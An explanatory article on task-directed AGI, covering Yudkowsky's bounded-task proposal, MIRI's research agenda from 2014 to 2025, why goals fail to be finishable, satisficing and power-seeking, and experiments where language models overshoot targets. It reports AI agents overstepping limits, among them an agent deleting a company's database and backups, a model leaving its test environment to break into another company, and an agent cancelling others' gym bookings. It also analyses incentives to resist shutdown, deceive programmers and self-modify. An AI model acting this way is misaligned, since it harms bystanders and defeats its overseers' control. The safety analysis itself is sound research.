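# Task-Limited AGI: General Systems That Complete a Bounded Task and Stop

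## Task-directed AGI: definition, contrast with a sovereign, and requirements

A task-directed AGI is a proposed kind of artificial general intelligence that carries out limited orders from its users and stops working on each order once it has achieved the result. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), developed the idea in the mid-2010s on Arbital, an explanatory website where he wrote much of the material on AI safety. He contrasted it with a general AI that pursues long-term goals on its own judgment. He hoped that a system with a small, finishable job would be easier to make safe, and that a well-chosen job could still make the system worth building.

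### Background terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system that is competent across most kinds of intellectual work, though writers differ on how competent it must be. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), sets the threshold at the level of a median human on most cognitive tasks and reserves "superintelligence" for systems that outperform large groups of experts at virtually everything. Writers on task-directed AGI mostly ignore this distinction. Their examples include a system that might invent and deploy nanotechnology, which is far above DeepMind's threshold for AGI.

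Alignment is, roughly, the problem of getting AI systems to act as people want. The word has at least three technical uses, which Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026) distinguish in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*: making a system reliably do what its developers intend, keeping deployed systems from worsening undesirable social trends, and keeping a very capable system from optimizing the world toward something nobody wanted. Work on task-directed AGI addresses the third problem.

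A utility function assigns a number to every possible outcome, with higher numbers for better outcomes. An expected-utility maximizer is an agent that looks at each policy (each course of action open to it), multiplies the utility of every outcome by the probability of that outcome under the policy, adds up the products, and picks the policy with the largest total:

E[U | π] = Σ P(o | π) · U(o), summed over all outcomes o.

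Any gain in utility counts, however small. A policy that scores 0.9901 beats one that scores 0.99, even if it takes a thousand times the effort, unless the utility function accounts for effort.

An instrumental goal is something an agent pursues because it helps with something else. Some instrumental goals, such as Genewein and colleagues' examples of resource acquisition and self-preservation, help with nearly everything, so agents with quite different final goals tend to converge on them. The stock illustration is an agent that wants as many paperclips as possible. According to LessWrong's entry on the *paperclip maximizer*, such an agent would seek matter and energy, do whatever science helped it get more of them, and keep its utility function unchanged, since a change of goal would mean fewer paperclips. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence* compares this to chess, where an observer too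 weak to predict a strong player's next move can still predict that the player will win. Similarly, someone who does not know whether a superintelligent agent wants paperclips or diamonds can still make a fair guess at some of its intermediate steps.

### Oracles, genies and sovereigns

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted strong AIs into types, or "castes". *Superintelligence 15*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, describes an oracle as an AI that only answers questions, a genie as one that carries out a high-level command and then waits for another, and a sovereign as one that acts autonomously in the world to pursue objectives that may be very long-range. Bostrom also discusses tools, which need not be goal-directed.

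*Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (2017) points out that an oracle can affect the world only through its user, which makes it look like the cautious choice. Yudkowsky argued early on that a system producing superintelligent answers is already doing powerful optimization when it decides what to learn, what to compute and which of countless possible sentences to output. He was replying to people who inferred that an oracle would need no goals. Bostrom's comparison favours the oracle over the genie in one respect. Builders who plan to confine a genie physically might do better to deny it access to the world and ask it for blueprints.

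Bostrom thinks the distinction between a genie and a sovereign is a fine one. In his view, each type of system could more or less emulate the others, so the types differ in how people try to control them but hardly at all in what they could ultimately do. He also doubts that their ranking by safety is as obvious as it looks, because a genie depends on whoever commands it, and that may be a single person.

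Yudkowsky took over the word "genie" and tightened the idea. In Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* the system follows a series of orders from humans, and each order must be one that a bounded amount of effort and resources can satisfy. That second condition is the real addition. Bostrom's genie waits for its next command, but nothing in the description stops the first command from being "make as many paperclips as possible", in which case the genie never gets round to waiting. Arbital's *Task (AI goal)* rules that order out, because more effort would always fulfil it further. A task in this sense has an end in space, in time and in effort. (The exact test is subtler than it sounds, and a later section works through it.)

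Yudkowsky counts three designs as special cases of task-directed AGI: oracles; AIs that modify themselves little or not at all, so their algorithms stay mostly known and stable; and behaviorist genies, which avoid modeling human minds in detail.

### Four claimed advantages, and a drawback

Yudkowsky claims only that a task-directed AGI might be easier to make safe than a sovereign, reducing the problem from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult". Arbital gives four reasons.

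A task-directed AGI can put questions to its operator (the person or group giving it tasks) before and during its work, so a misunderstanding need not be fatal. This helps only if the system notices that something is ambiguous. *Superintelligence 15* makes a similar point about genies that describe their plans in advance. A short description of a large and complicated future has to leave most of it out, and the system can flag a troubling detail only if it already suspects that the detail would trouble someone. A preview therefore helps little when the system is wrong about its user's values and doesn't know where.

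A task-directed AGI needs only enough ability to do its one job, so the claim is that designers could limit its abilities without defeating its purpose. A sovereign would presumably improve itself as far as it could, since more ability always serves an open-ended goal. A task-directed AGI might still improve itself too, so designers would have to impose the limit.

The job ends when the system achieves the result. Further effort should then gain it nothing, so it has no reason to keep acquiring resources.

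One job is also easier to describe than everything people care about. It is hard to specify "cure cancer" so that the patients survive and nothing else goes badly wrong, but a complete account of human values is presumably harder. Yudkowsky's earlier essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* shows how hard even the smaller problem can be. It describes an imaginary device, the Outcome Pump, that brings about whatever outcome its user specifies. If the user asks only for his mother to be out of a burning building, the building may explode and throw her out. If he forbids explosions, she falls from a second-story window and breaks her neck. Each added condition rules out one bad way of getting her out but leaves others. The advantage of specifying a single job therefore depends on how far a general restraint, such as changing little or staying close to familiar methods, can replace an endless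 list of conditions.

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, doubted much of this when replying to Yudkowsky in the comments on the same Arbital entry. He proposed converting any safe genie into a "pseudo-genie". Whenever the original would consult a human, the pseudo-genie does so only with some small probability. Otherwise it predicts the human's answer and acts as if the human had given it. Christiano argued that the pseudo-genie could fail catastrophically only where it predicted wrongly or where the original genie would have failed anyway. If so, constant human involvement adds little safety and has a serious drawback, since every medium- or long-term decision has to wait for a person. He also doubted that a system could carry out instructions well without being about equally good at predicting its user.

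Yudkowsky conceded most of the conversion argument but disputed the premise about prediction. He did not expect the genies worth building to predict people reliably at the most critical moments. Suppose a human can look into ten barrels and the AI cannot, and the first nine hold red balls. The AI reasonably predicts red for the tenth, but it holds white ones. Or suppose a person would raise an important objection about once in a hundred rounds of commands. The AI's best guess in any single round is that the person won't object, but leaving the objection out of all hundred rounds could be a disaster.

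The remaining disagreement is about which parts of human wishes a machine can learn easily. Yudkowsky put the chance that a sovereign is a lot harder to build than a cautious genie at above 50 percent, a fairly modest figure for the main premise of a research program. His reason was that perhaps nearly all the difficulty lies in getting an AI to do anything one specifies and in keeping its goals stable when it modifies itself. Both kinds of system need that, so a sovereign would then be almost no harder to build than a genie. Even if Christiano is right about the questions, his pseudo-genie is still built from a genie with limited orders, so the limit on power and the finishable job remain.

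Yudkowsky names moral hazard as the drawback of a task-directed AGI. Whoever commands one faces temptation with every order for as long as it runs, while the builders of a sovereign face it mainly during construction. A later LessWrong essay, *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, raises the same worry and expresses the hope that people with an obedient AGI will use it to prepare a trustworthy sovereign before someone ruthless takes control.

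### Painting all the cars pink

*Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* (Yudkowsky, 2016) defines a safe task-directed AGI as one that people can safely ask to paint all the cars on Earth pink. The order is deliberately silly and leaves no doubt about what the person wants. Yudkowsky uses this example to derive what he calls a preliminary list of requirements.

1. The system must identify the right goal. A programmer holds a picture of a pink car up to a webcam and says "do this", and all the system receives is a field of pixels. It might aim for more pink pixels in the webcam's view, or try to make the programmer show it more pictures, or get people to go out and photograph cars. It might also paint the cars white, since white paint is cheaper and looks pink under pink light. LessWrong's entry on the *task identification problem* treats this as mainly a matter of communication, and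 adds that some designs may force operators to use labeled examples in place of language.

2. It must do only that. This requirement guards against an AI that goes on to fill its future light cone (every place its effects could ever reach) with tiny pink cars, or builds a second AI that does so. It also rules out painting everything in sight pink so as to be sure of catching anything that might count as a car. A crude order to change as little as possible would bring failures of its own, such as freezing everything within reach, or altering people's brains so that nobody notices the new color.

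3. It must harm nobody on the way. The system should not shoot a person who is standing between the painter and the car, or run that person over by accident, or choose a poisonous paint because it costs less. None of these would make the cars any less pink.

4. Its operators must be able to abort the job. If the system has released self-replicating machines to do the painting, an abort button that switches off only the AI leaves the machines running. Yudkowsky suggests calling a plan abortable if it can turn, at any moment and fairly quickly, into a plan with low impact.

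5. It must take no more power than the job needs. Here the danger is the convergent one: more computing power, more factories and more money would all help with painting cars. The system should not want to improve itself or control resources beyond what the painting requires, and it should ask before it develops a new technology or takes over new resources even for the painting itself.

Similar failures have already occurred in much more ordinary systems. *AIs as Modern Genies* (Schneier and Raghavan, September 2026) describes three cases. An AI agent doing a routine company job ran into a problem and deleted the company's database and its backups. An unreleased OpenAI model left its isolated environment during a hacking test and broke into another company. A third agent got its user into a full gym class by working out how to cancel other people's reservations. The paper proposes a "genie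 coefficient" to measure how far an agent's actions drift from what the person meant. The gym case is the most relevant here because booking one place in one class is about as bounded as a task can be, yet other people lost their places when the agent completed it. Harmlessness is a separate requirement because a bounded goal does nothing by itself to protect bystanders.

### Autonomy, and the order of thinking

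The name "task AI" has misled some readers. A commenter on Arbital's entry about tasks reported that he and a colleague had both taken it to mean a system that does not act on its own, partly because it sounds like "tool AI". The term "tool AI" does stress human control. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), for instance, uses it for AI that stays a controllable tool for people and never becomes a rival or a replacement. The commenter gathered that Yudkowsky meant an "optionally autonomous satisficing agent". A satisficing agent accepts any plan that clears a set threshold instead of looking for the best one.

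Whether a system is task-directed depends on whether its goal has an end, not on its autonomy, which is how much it does between human decisions. A machine could run a worldwide fleet of paint robots for a year without asking a question and still be task-directed, as long as it was working toward a result it could finish. A machine that asked permission for every step would not be task-directed if its goal were to make as many paperclips as possible. Bostrom's labels are less useful here because they depend largely on oversight. *Superintelligence 15* observes that, by that measure, an AI that held an office job and never took over anything would count as a sovereign.

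Yudkowsky advises thinking about sovereigns first, even though he suspects they are impossibly hard to build in practice. He thinks that people notice many of the important problems only when they imagine building a sovereign, and that those who start with a modest machine dismiss problems too early. He therefore recommends listing everything that could go wrong with a sovereign, then checking which problems become easier for a particular task-directed design. For example, someone who starts with the car painter may never ask whether an AI keeps its goals when it rewrites its own code, because painting cars doesn't seem to require any rewriting. The question is obvious for a sovereign, which presumably improves itself without limit. But it also applies to the car painter, which might find that building another AI is the quickest way to get the painting done.

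## How the research agenda formed, 2014 to 2017

When Bostrom's *Superintelligence* appeared in 2014, MIRI was used to planning for a sovereign that would follow humanity's coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), which is roughly what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. In a video online by 2011, when MIRI was still called the Singularity Institute, Yudkowsky described his job as working out how to build a "friendly AI" and then building one. "Someone has to do it," he said. "'Someone' is us." Wei Dai had argued against the plan since 2004, and the video came up again in the comments on his 2025 essay, *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*.

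People who were close to MIRI disagree about how far it meant to build such a system itself. Wei Dai first wrote that MIRI had planned "to take over the world" with a friendly AI, then changed this to "world-altering" after a discussion with readers. A commenter with about ten years of regular contact with MIRI's researchers remembered the plan as making technical progress, building up a public research field, and improving the judgment of the people who would make the big decisions. In its 2024 strategy update, MIRI says that from 2013 it focused on theoretical research and on helping the young alignment field outside MIRI. These accounts may conflict less than they seem to, because a small group of theorists can take a sovereign as its target for years without coming close to building one.

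### The 2014 agenda

That theoretical work got its programmatic statement from two MIRI researchers, Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*. They took a good deal from *Superintelligence*, including the argument that most goals would give a very capable agent reasons to deceive its programmers and resist correction. They call a smarter-than-human system "aligned" if it reliably pursues beneficial goals, and they see three challenges in building one:

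- Highly reliable agent design means finding an architecture that will pursue the objectives it has, whatever they are, even in situations its programmers never imagined.
- Error tolerance means designing a system that cooperates while its programmers fix it, since the early versions will contain mistakes.
- Value specification means giving the system goals that really are beneficial, probably by having it learn what to value.

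Four of the agenda's six research topics concern reliable agent design. They include decision theory and how an agent can reason about another agent more intelligent than itself. Of the remaining two topics, one concerns error tolerance and the other value specification.

This scheme does not require a task that ends. Soares and Fallenstein's example of a simple, concrete goal rates an agent by how much diamond its environment contains after it has acted. This would fail Arbital's test for a task, because more diamond is always better. But they also say that people need not solve everything in advance, because early smarter-than-human systems could do some of the later design work if people could trust them enough. They therefore favor research needed to build "a minimal reliable generally intelligent system". MIRI used the word "minimal" again three years later in its own version of a staged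 plan.

### When the target changed

Yudkowsky started Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* entry in June 2015 and was still revising it in March 2017. These dates matter because nobody seems to know exactly when MIRI changed its goal. One commenter on Wei Dai's essay recalled an intentional switch "around 2016", but wasn't sure of the year. Before the switch, MIRI aimed to design a sovereign that would carry out CEV. Afterwards it aimed for a limited, correctable AI for science and engineering, which would stabilize the world until a team of people, probably running as software copies of human minds, could solve the full problem. Another commenter had read nearly everything Yudkowsky had written before moving to the San Francisco Bay Area in 2015, but still did not know when his view had changed.

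Yudkowsky had described the idea in an Arbital entry by the middle of 2015, so a switch in 2016 can only have been MIRI adopting something he had already worked out. In the entry he still presented a task-directed AGI as one option, with arguments for and against it, whereas a new research agenda in 2016 took it as a premise.

### Eight problems for advanced machine learning

In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2016), Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues left the theory of reliable agents to the older agenda and organized their own around value specification and error tolerance. Their opening example is a team that wants a machine-learning system to plan a search for a cure for Parkinson's disease. The team might approve a plan to rent computers and search broadly through possible remedies, but reject a plan to fill the world with robotic laboratories that work fast and do great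 damage to the biosphere. The aim is a system that reliably produces plans like the first.

The lead author, Jessica Taylor, stated the premise more explicitly in a 2016 talk, which MIRI published as *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*. She named three assumptions: that future AI will probably resemble today's machine learning, that AGI may arrive within a couple of decades, and that building a task-directed AGI is a good idea. She was not confident of all three. She counted "cure cancer" and "build a million houses" as tasks, once people have done some work to clarify them, but considered "learn human values and do what people would approve of on reflection" too abstract to be defined in terms of particular things in the world. She hoped that a system with a more modest goal would still be enough to prevent a global catastrophe, after which people could build more ambitious systems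 under less time pressure.

The agenda lists eight problems. Later sections take up most of them in detail.

| Problem | What a solution would provide | Use in a task-limited system |
|---|---|---|
| Inductive ambiguity identification | A system that notices when its examples leave a new case undecided | It asks the operator before acting on a misreading |
| Robust human imitation | A system that can copy a person doing difficult work | It mostly keeps to familiar methods |
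| Informed oversight | Actions that a human overseer can accurately assess | The operator can judge its plans and results |
| Generalizable environmental goals | Goals about the world instead of about sensor readings | It does the job instead of faking the evidence |
| Conservative concepts | Learned categories that leave out strange borderline cases | It avoids products that only technically fit the order |
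| Impact measures | A penalty for changing the world more than the goal requires | It completes the job with few side effects |
| Mild optimization | A system that stops when it has achieved the goal pretty well | It doesn't spend ever more effort on tiny gains |
| Averting instrumental incentives | A system with no default reason to deceive people or compete for resources | Its operators can correct it, and it doesn't accumulate power |

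All eight would help with a task-directed AGI, but several would help about as much with a sovereign. Any AI that learns its goals from examples needs to notice ambiguity, and every AI needs goals that refer to the world. Mild optimization suits a limited order better, because a system with an open-ended goal would be doing its job badly if it stopped once things were pretty good. Impact measures also suit a limited order better, since a sovereign exists to change the world a great deal. Taylor groups both with averting instrumental incentives, as three responses to the danger that a powerful system might do something drastic, such as interfering with the people who could switch it off, to make an already likely success slightly more likely.

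Taylor and colleagues rule out any solution that depends on the system's failure to discover some fact or think of some strategy, because a more capable system would eventually do so. They also want guarantees on the order of "zero significant mistakes" after an initial period. Few machine learning researchers in 2016 were trying to prove guarantees like these.

### The comparison with Concrete Problems

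The other safety agenda of that year, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues, took a more empirical approach. Taylor and colleagues describe it as more concrete than their own and find a fair amount of overlap. Their "inductive ambiguity identification", for instance, is very close to Amodei's "robustness to distributional change", the problem of a system meeting cases unlike those it trained on. The boundaries differ slightly, since Amodei's group treats supervising systems whose work takes a lot of effort to check as a separate problem. The agendas overlap partly because Paul Christiano co-wrote *Concrete Problems* and conversations with him had inspired some of MIRI's topics.

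The two groups differed more over which problems to choose. Amodei's group looked for problems that researchers could study with existing methods and perhaps demonstrate in existing systems, such as how a learning agent can explore safely. Work on the *Concrete Problems* agenda would therefore be useful whether or not anyone built a task-directed AGI. Taylor and colleagues deliberately spent more time on topics with little prior research. Work on some of MIRI's problems, especially mild optimization, would be much less useful if the first AGI turned out to be a sovereign.

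*Concrete Problems* also led MIRI to cut back on general outreach to AI researchers and put more effort into collaborating with people it knew at OpenAI, Google Brain and DeepMind, according to MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017).

### 2017 and "minimal aligned AGI"

In the same April 2017 strategy post, MIRI reported that its senior staff now expected AGI moderately sooner, partly because AlphaGo had beaten top Go players without any great conceptual breakthrough. MIRI still thought there was a medium-to-high probability that AGI would not exist by 2035. If AGI arrived sooner, it was more likely to resemble existing machine learning, which should have favored the 2016 agenda.

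By its own ratings, MIRI was making the least progress on the research closest to a task-directed AGI at about the time it was putting such a system at the center of its strategy. Each year it rated its progress in every research area from 1 ("limited") to 5 ("sizable"), according to the largest technical result. It classed most work on the 2016 agenda under error tolerance or value specification. MIRI had predicted a 3 for error tolerance in both 2015 and 2016 but gave it a 1 each year. Value specification got a 1 and then a 2. Work on logical uncertainty and related questions, which belonged to the 2014 theory of reliable agents, got a 5 in both years. For 2017, Nate Soares, who set MIRI's strategy, predicted a 1 for both error tolerance and value specification. These predictions partly reflect how many hours MIRI planned to spend on each area, so they are weak evidence about how hard the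 problems are.

The April post promised a fuller account of "task-directed AGI" and of ways to limit its work. In its fundraising post of 1 December, MIRI (2017) gave an outline, reasoning backward from a good long-run future:

1. People want the best long-run future, but they know too little about it to choose safely now.
2. They therefore need a stable period in which to learn and to solve the alignment problem in full.
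3. To reach it, someone must first end the "acute risk period", in which AGI could cause an existential catastrophe.
4. That requires some technology that reduces the risk.
5. The likeliest way to get it in time is for task-based AGI systems to do a small set of concrete scientific and engineering jobs.
6. Those jobs require a "minimal aligned AGI".

MIRI thought these steps depended on a well-run project with a technical lead, developers who understand what each part of their system is doing, and an early choice of AI designs that people can understand. It aimed its own research at that choice of designs. It did not think any existing project met these conditions. A later section discusses whether one limited system could end the danger.

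Some readers soon mistook "minimal aligned AGI" for "minimally aligned AGI", as if MIRI were recommending a bare minimum of safety work. In *Two clarifications about “Strategic Background”*, Rob Bensinger of MIRI explained that the system should have only the abilities it needs to end the acute risk period, because every extra ability is one more thing to align and one more thing that can fail. He added that its developers should make alignment their top priority. Bensinger also corrected people who had read the steps as MIRI's plan for itself. The steps described the course of events that would surprise MIRI least if things went well, and MIRI was not trying to develop AGI.

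### The unexplained change of plan

MIRI had also promised to explain the steps further. When a reader, Issa Rice, asked in the comments on Bensinger's post what had happened to the explanation, the reply was that a November 2018 post covered MIRI's plans for itself. MIRI considered some of its views on what AGI developers and the world should do fairly sensitive, and it had repeatedly failed to write them up in a way it was comfortable publishing. It expected to publish nothing large on the subject in the next six months.

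Rice then made a more basic complaint, that he could not tell whether "minimal aligned AGI" was another name for a task-directed AGI, a broader class, or a first machine that would build the task-directed one. If it was a first machine, he wrote, MIRI had gone from one step (build a sovereign) to two (build a task-directed AGI, then a sovereign) to three (build a minimal aligned AGI, then a task-directed AGI, then a sovereign), and had never said why three was the right number. He added, crediting Wei Dai, that MIRI had not explained the move from one step to two either. No one in the thread answered the question.

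The third step looks like a misunderstanding. MIRI's December post describes a "two-step process", and the most natural reading is that "task-based" refers to the system's work while "minimal" refers to how capable it is. Rice and Wei Dai have a stronger case about the second step. MIRI defended that step in 2017, as Taylor had the year before, by arguing that people who make irreversible decisions about the long-term future in a hurry will probably make terrible ones, so the immediate danger has to be dealt with first. But that argument would have applied just as well in 2011, when Yudkowsky was planning to build a friendly AI directly, and MIRI didn't say what it had learned since then.

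### What became of the program

By December 2017 MIRI no longer presented the 2016 agenda as a separate program. MIRI grouped most of that agenda under "robust delegation", one of four strands of its agent foundations research. In April 2017 it had announced new exploratory research that it would keep private until at least late 2017, to avoid accidentally hastening AGI and to spare researchers from weighing the risks of every result. In November 2018 it made secrecy the default for new results.

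In December 2020 Soares wrote that the research push MIRI began in 2017 had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. After two years of looking for better plans, MIRI turned in 2023 to policy and public communication, with research likely to be a lower priority than either. MIRI explained that it had less hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and that the public and policymakers had taken its warnings more seriously than it expected. One staff member, Lisa Thiergart, dissented in a footnote, arguing that research was still what MIRI did best. By then Soares and Yudkowsky thought that humanity should not attempt technical alignment at its present level of intelligence and should first look for ways to enhance human minds.

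When MIRI (2025) asked for donations again, it listed a technical governance team and a book among its recent outputs. As in 2017, it wants the acute danger to end before anyone settles the long-run future. It once expected a task-based AGI to end that danger, but now hopes governments will do so through an international agreement to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI.

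## What makes a goal finishable

MIRI's program assumed that designers could give a machine an order it could finish. Such an order is surprisingly hard to write. Arbital's entry on tasks explains why with a scene from a Disney cartoon in which Mickey Mouse, as the sorcerer's apprentice, enchants a broom to fill a cauldron, and the broom keeps pouring water until the workshop floods.

### The cauldron

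Suppose Mickey gives the broom a deadline of 1 pm and this utility function:

U = 1 if the cauldron is at least 90 percent full at 1 pm, and U = 0 otherwise.

This looks about as modest as a goal can be. It concerns a single cauldron, nothing after 1 pm affects the score, and the score can't exceed 1, so an overflowing cauldron scores no better than a full one. If the broom earned a point for every bucket instead, it would have an obvious reason to keep pouring.

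The problem is that the broom maximizes expected utility and is never certain of its score. Because U can only be 0 or 1, a policy's expected utility is the probability that the cauldron will be full at 1 pm if the broom follows that policy. A sensible reasoner never gives a claim about the physical world a probability of exactly 1 (statisticians call this Cromwell's rule). The broom's camera might be faulty, or its memory of the last ten buckets might be wrong, so the probability stays below 1 and another bucket can raise it slightly.

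Whether the broom stops depends heavily on the rule it uses to choose. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose it can stop once the cauldron looks full, or pour one or two more buckets to be safe.

| Policy | Probability of a full cauldron (the maximizer's score) | Score after a cost of 0.01 per extra bucket | Expected utility of at least 0.95? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop when it looks full | 0.97 | 0.970 | Yes |
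| Pour one more bucket | 0.995 | 0.985 | Yes |
| Pour two more buckets | 0.999 | 0.979 | Yes |

A maximizer prefers two extra buckets to one, and would prefer three to two if the third raised the probability to 0.9995. When more water no longer helps, it can check the cauldron for leaks, install a second camera, or stop Mickey from emptying the cauldron by mistake. The deadline helps little because it limits which events count but not how much the broom does before 1 pm. A very capable broom could do a great deal by then, including building more brooms.

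If each extra bucket carries a penalty of 0.01, the best policy is to pour exactly one. The penalty also sets a firm upper limit. When the cauldron looks full, the broom can raise the probability by at most 0.03, so three extra buckets would lose at least as much as they could gain. But this only works if the penalty covers every kind of effort. If Mickey penalizes buckets but not cameras, the broom can keep adding cameras forever. The penalty also has to be about the right size. If filling an empty cauldron takes 30 buckets and each carries a penalty of 0.04, the total penalty is 1.2, which is more than a full cauldron is worth, so the broom never starts.

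A satisficer with a threshold of 0.95 can stop as soon as the cauldron looks full. It has no reason to aim for 0.999 when 0.97 already exceeds the threshold.

### The test

Arbital's test for a task follows from this comparison. A goal fails if there is an endless series of policies π₁, π₂, π₃ and so on, in which each policy takes more effort than the one before and the agent prefers it to the one before. For the maximizing broom, such a series exists:

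E[U | π₁] < E[U | π₂] < E[U | π₃] < …

The gains can shrink toward nothing, and the series still never ends.

The test applies to a utility function together with a rule for choosing policies. Mickey's utility function fails under maximization and passes under satisficing, so the utility function alone doesn't determine whether a goal is finishable. Capping the score is not enough either. Taylor and colleagues give the example of a system told to make only 1,000 paperclips, which uses all its resources to make sure that it really made 1,000 and that its sensors are working.

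A goal can also be limited in amount and still have no end. A thermostat brings a room to a set temperature and no further, but it has to keep holding it there. Roland Pihlakas, an independent researcher who argues for building AI around goals limited in this way, notes in *Why modelling multi objective homeostasis is essential* that an agent tasked with producing 100 paperclips need not keep the number at 100 afterward. If it did, it would have to guard the paperclips indefinitely. Mickey's order avoids this because it requires a full cauldron at one particular time.

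Arbital hedges its claim for the satisficing broom ("we think", "so far as we know"), and the claim is quite narrow. The test is about what an agent prefers, so an agent can pass while doing something enormous, as long as it didn't prefer that to doing something small. The satisficing broom could flood the whole workshop and still meet its threshold.

### What a satisficer may accept

Herbert Simon described satisficing in the 1950s as an alternative to maximizing, and Bostrom suggested it for advanced AI in *Superintelligence*. It has at least three known defects, all of which arise because a threshold determines which plans are acceptable but not which of those the agent will choose.

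The simplest defect concerns the order in which the agent searches. Taylor and colleagues imagine telling a clever system to make at least 1,234,567 paperclips with a 99.9 percent chance of success. The first plan it considers might be to make as many paperclips as physically possible. That plan may well clear the threshold, so the system stops looking and carries it out. According to Taylor and colleagues, Bostrom acknowledges this flaw. There is some reason to expect extreme plans early in a search, because they can be easy to describe. "As many as possible" requires no estimate of how many machines would be enough. A stricter threshold makes matters worse by ruling out modest plans that carry a little more risk of failure. (A quantilizer, which picks at random from the better part of a trusted range of actions, is one attempt to deal with this.)

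Stuart Armstrong, an alignment researcher, raised a different problem. A satisficer may accept a plan to turn itself into a maximizer. Suppose the broom can rewrite its own program. It could replace "accept 0.95" with "get the highest probability you can" and run the new program. The new program would presumably fill the cauldron with a probability well above 0.95, so the plan is acceptable. The plan may also be easy to find, since the broom doesn't have to work out the details of the job. After the rewrite, the broom would no longer pass the test for a task.

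This argument shows only that the threshold permits such a change, not that a satisficer would seek it. A satisficer that considers an ordinary bucket plan first will use the bucket. But designers who rely on the threshold for safety need it to exclude the rewrite, and it doesn't. Taylor and colleagues think the problem would be much simpler if designers could build systems that don't try to modify themselves or hand off their computation to the outside world. Designers could then adjust a system's abilities until it could only get good-enough results, without worrying that it would acquire the means to do more. That solution requires a safety property that satisficing does not provide.

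Satisficing also does not remove the tendency to seek power. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) describes an agent as seeking power when it moves toward situations that leave many options open. The paper uses a simplified game of Pac-Man with three possible endings: a ghost kills Pac-Man immediately, he survives and ends up with a cherry, or he survives and ends up with an apple.

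There are six ways to assign utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to the three endings. A maximizer lets the ghost win only when that ending has a utility of 10, which happens in two of the six assignments, so Pac-Man survives in the other four. The satisficer in this example picks at random among all endings with a utility of at least 3. In four assignments, the ghost and one fruit are both acceptable, so Pac-Man has an even chance of surviving. In the other two, only the fruits are acceptable, so he is certain to survive. His average chance of survival over the six assignments is two-thirds under both rules, and it would be the same if the agent ignored the utilities and picked an ending at random.

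Pac-Man tends to survive because two of the three endings require it, and this has little to do with how hard the agent tries. Turner and Tadepalli prove a general version for decision rules they call "retargetable". Roughly, a rule is retargetable if, whenever a goal leads the agent to the smaller set of outcomes, some rearrangement of that goal would lead it to the larger set. If each such goal has n distinct rearrangements that do this, then at least n times as many goals lead to the larger set as to the smaller one. In the maximizer's version of Pac-Man, n is 2. A rule that always picks the ghost is not retargetable, but it is useless for any other job. People want a task-directed AGI because they can give it many different orders, so it will almost certainly be retargetable.

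The theorem is about the number of possible goals, but Mickey does not choose his at random. He might pick an exception, such as a goal that the broom can meet only by switching itself off afterward. Satisficing alone is no reason to expect this. If he does not specify what should happen to the broom, it probably has many more acceptable ways to stay active than to shut down.

### Finishable parts

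Repairing the threshold would make only the system's top-level goal finishable. Arbital adds that every subprocess must be finishable too, which would rule out, for example, a process that tries to improve memory efficiency "as far as possible".

Suppose the broom accepts any plan with a success rate of 0.95, but one part of its program must estimate the water level as accurately as possible. Once the broom fills the cauldron, its main goal is complete. The estimating process can still gain a little accuracy from another camera, then from a faster computer, then from a better model of how light reflects off water. Like the maximizing broom, it always has another policy that it prefers to the current one.

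How much this matters depends on what the subprocess can do. If it gets one second of computing time and a fixed amount of memory, its goal can be open-ended without causing much trouble. If it can order equipment, write new programs or start other agents, limiting the broom's main goal protects nobody. In a conventional program, engineers can at least list the subprocesses and check each one. This is much harder in modern machine-learning systems, because training produces most of their internal workings and engineers may not know which subprocesses exist.

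### Language models with bounded goals

Language models are not built as expected-utility maximizers, so they might treat a limited goal as limited without any special design. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested this on two small models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini. It simplified some themes from the eight benchmarks in *From homeostasis to resource sharing* (Pihlakas and Pyykkö, 2024) into plain-text games. At each step, the model saw the rules, the full history and its latest rewards, and replied with one or two whole numbers. Each model played every game ten times, for 100 steps each time.

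In the simplest game, the model had to keep one quantity near a target. The quantity drifted randomly, mostly downward, and the model could add to it but not take any away. The model earned one point per unit consumed. When the quantity was more than 10 units from the target, the model lost ten points for each unit of distance. Both models largely succeeded, including when the quantity was too high and the right move was to wait.

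When managing two independent quantities, both models sometimes raised one far above its target. In one game GPT-4o mini behaved sensibly at first, then began adding steadily more to the second quantity, going from 15 to 20, 25, 30, and eventually 325. By step 100 that quantity was 10,978 units above its target of 100, while the other was 3 units above. Under the benchmark's formula, the model was earning about 325 points a step for consumption and losing about 110,000 for the excess. In another game the same model did well for 41 steps before it started to overshoot.

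Pihlakas and Kuriakose describe these failures as resembling a runaway optimizer, but the choices look at least as much like a model continuing a pattern of numbers. The game set no upper limit on consumption, so an agent trying to maximize it would have entered a huge number immediately instead of counting up in fives. In the game that went well for 41 steps, the model's late choices for the excessive quantity were 10, 9, 8, 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, even though each one made the excess worse. In a game about harvesting a renewable food supply, GPT-4o mini kept repeating the sequence 2, 3, 4 while the supply sat at its maximum, which an agent maximizing food would be unlikely to do. Pihlakas and Kuriakose list such self-imitation as one of several hypotheses, alongside a default toward maximization that models may have picked up in training. The abstract of a later version of *BioBlue* gives pattern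 repetition as its hypothesis but doesn't explain why the failures appear only when there is more than one objective.

A model that overshoots for this reason may be easier to correct than a true maximizer, since it doesn't search for ways around its limits, but it still doesn't stop. *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, a summary of the same experiments by Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta, reports that models usually did not recover once they had gone wrong.

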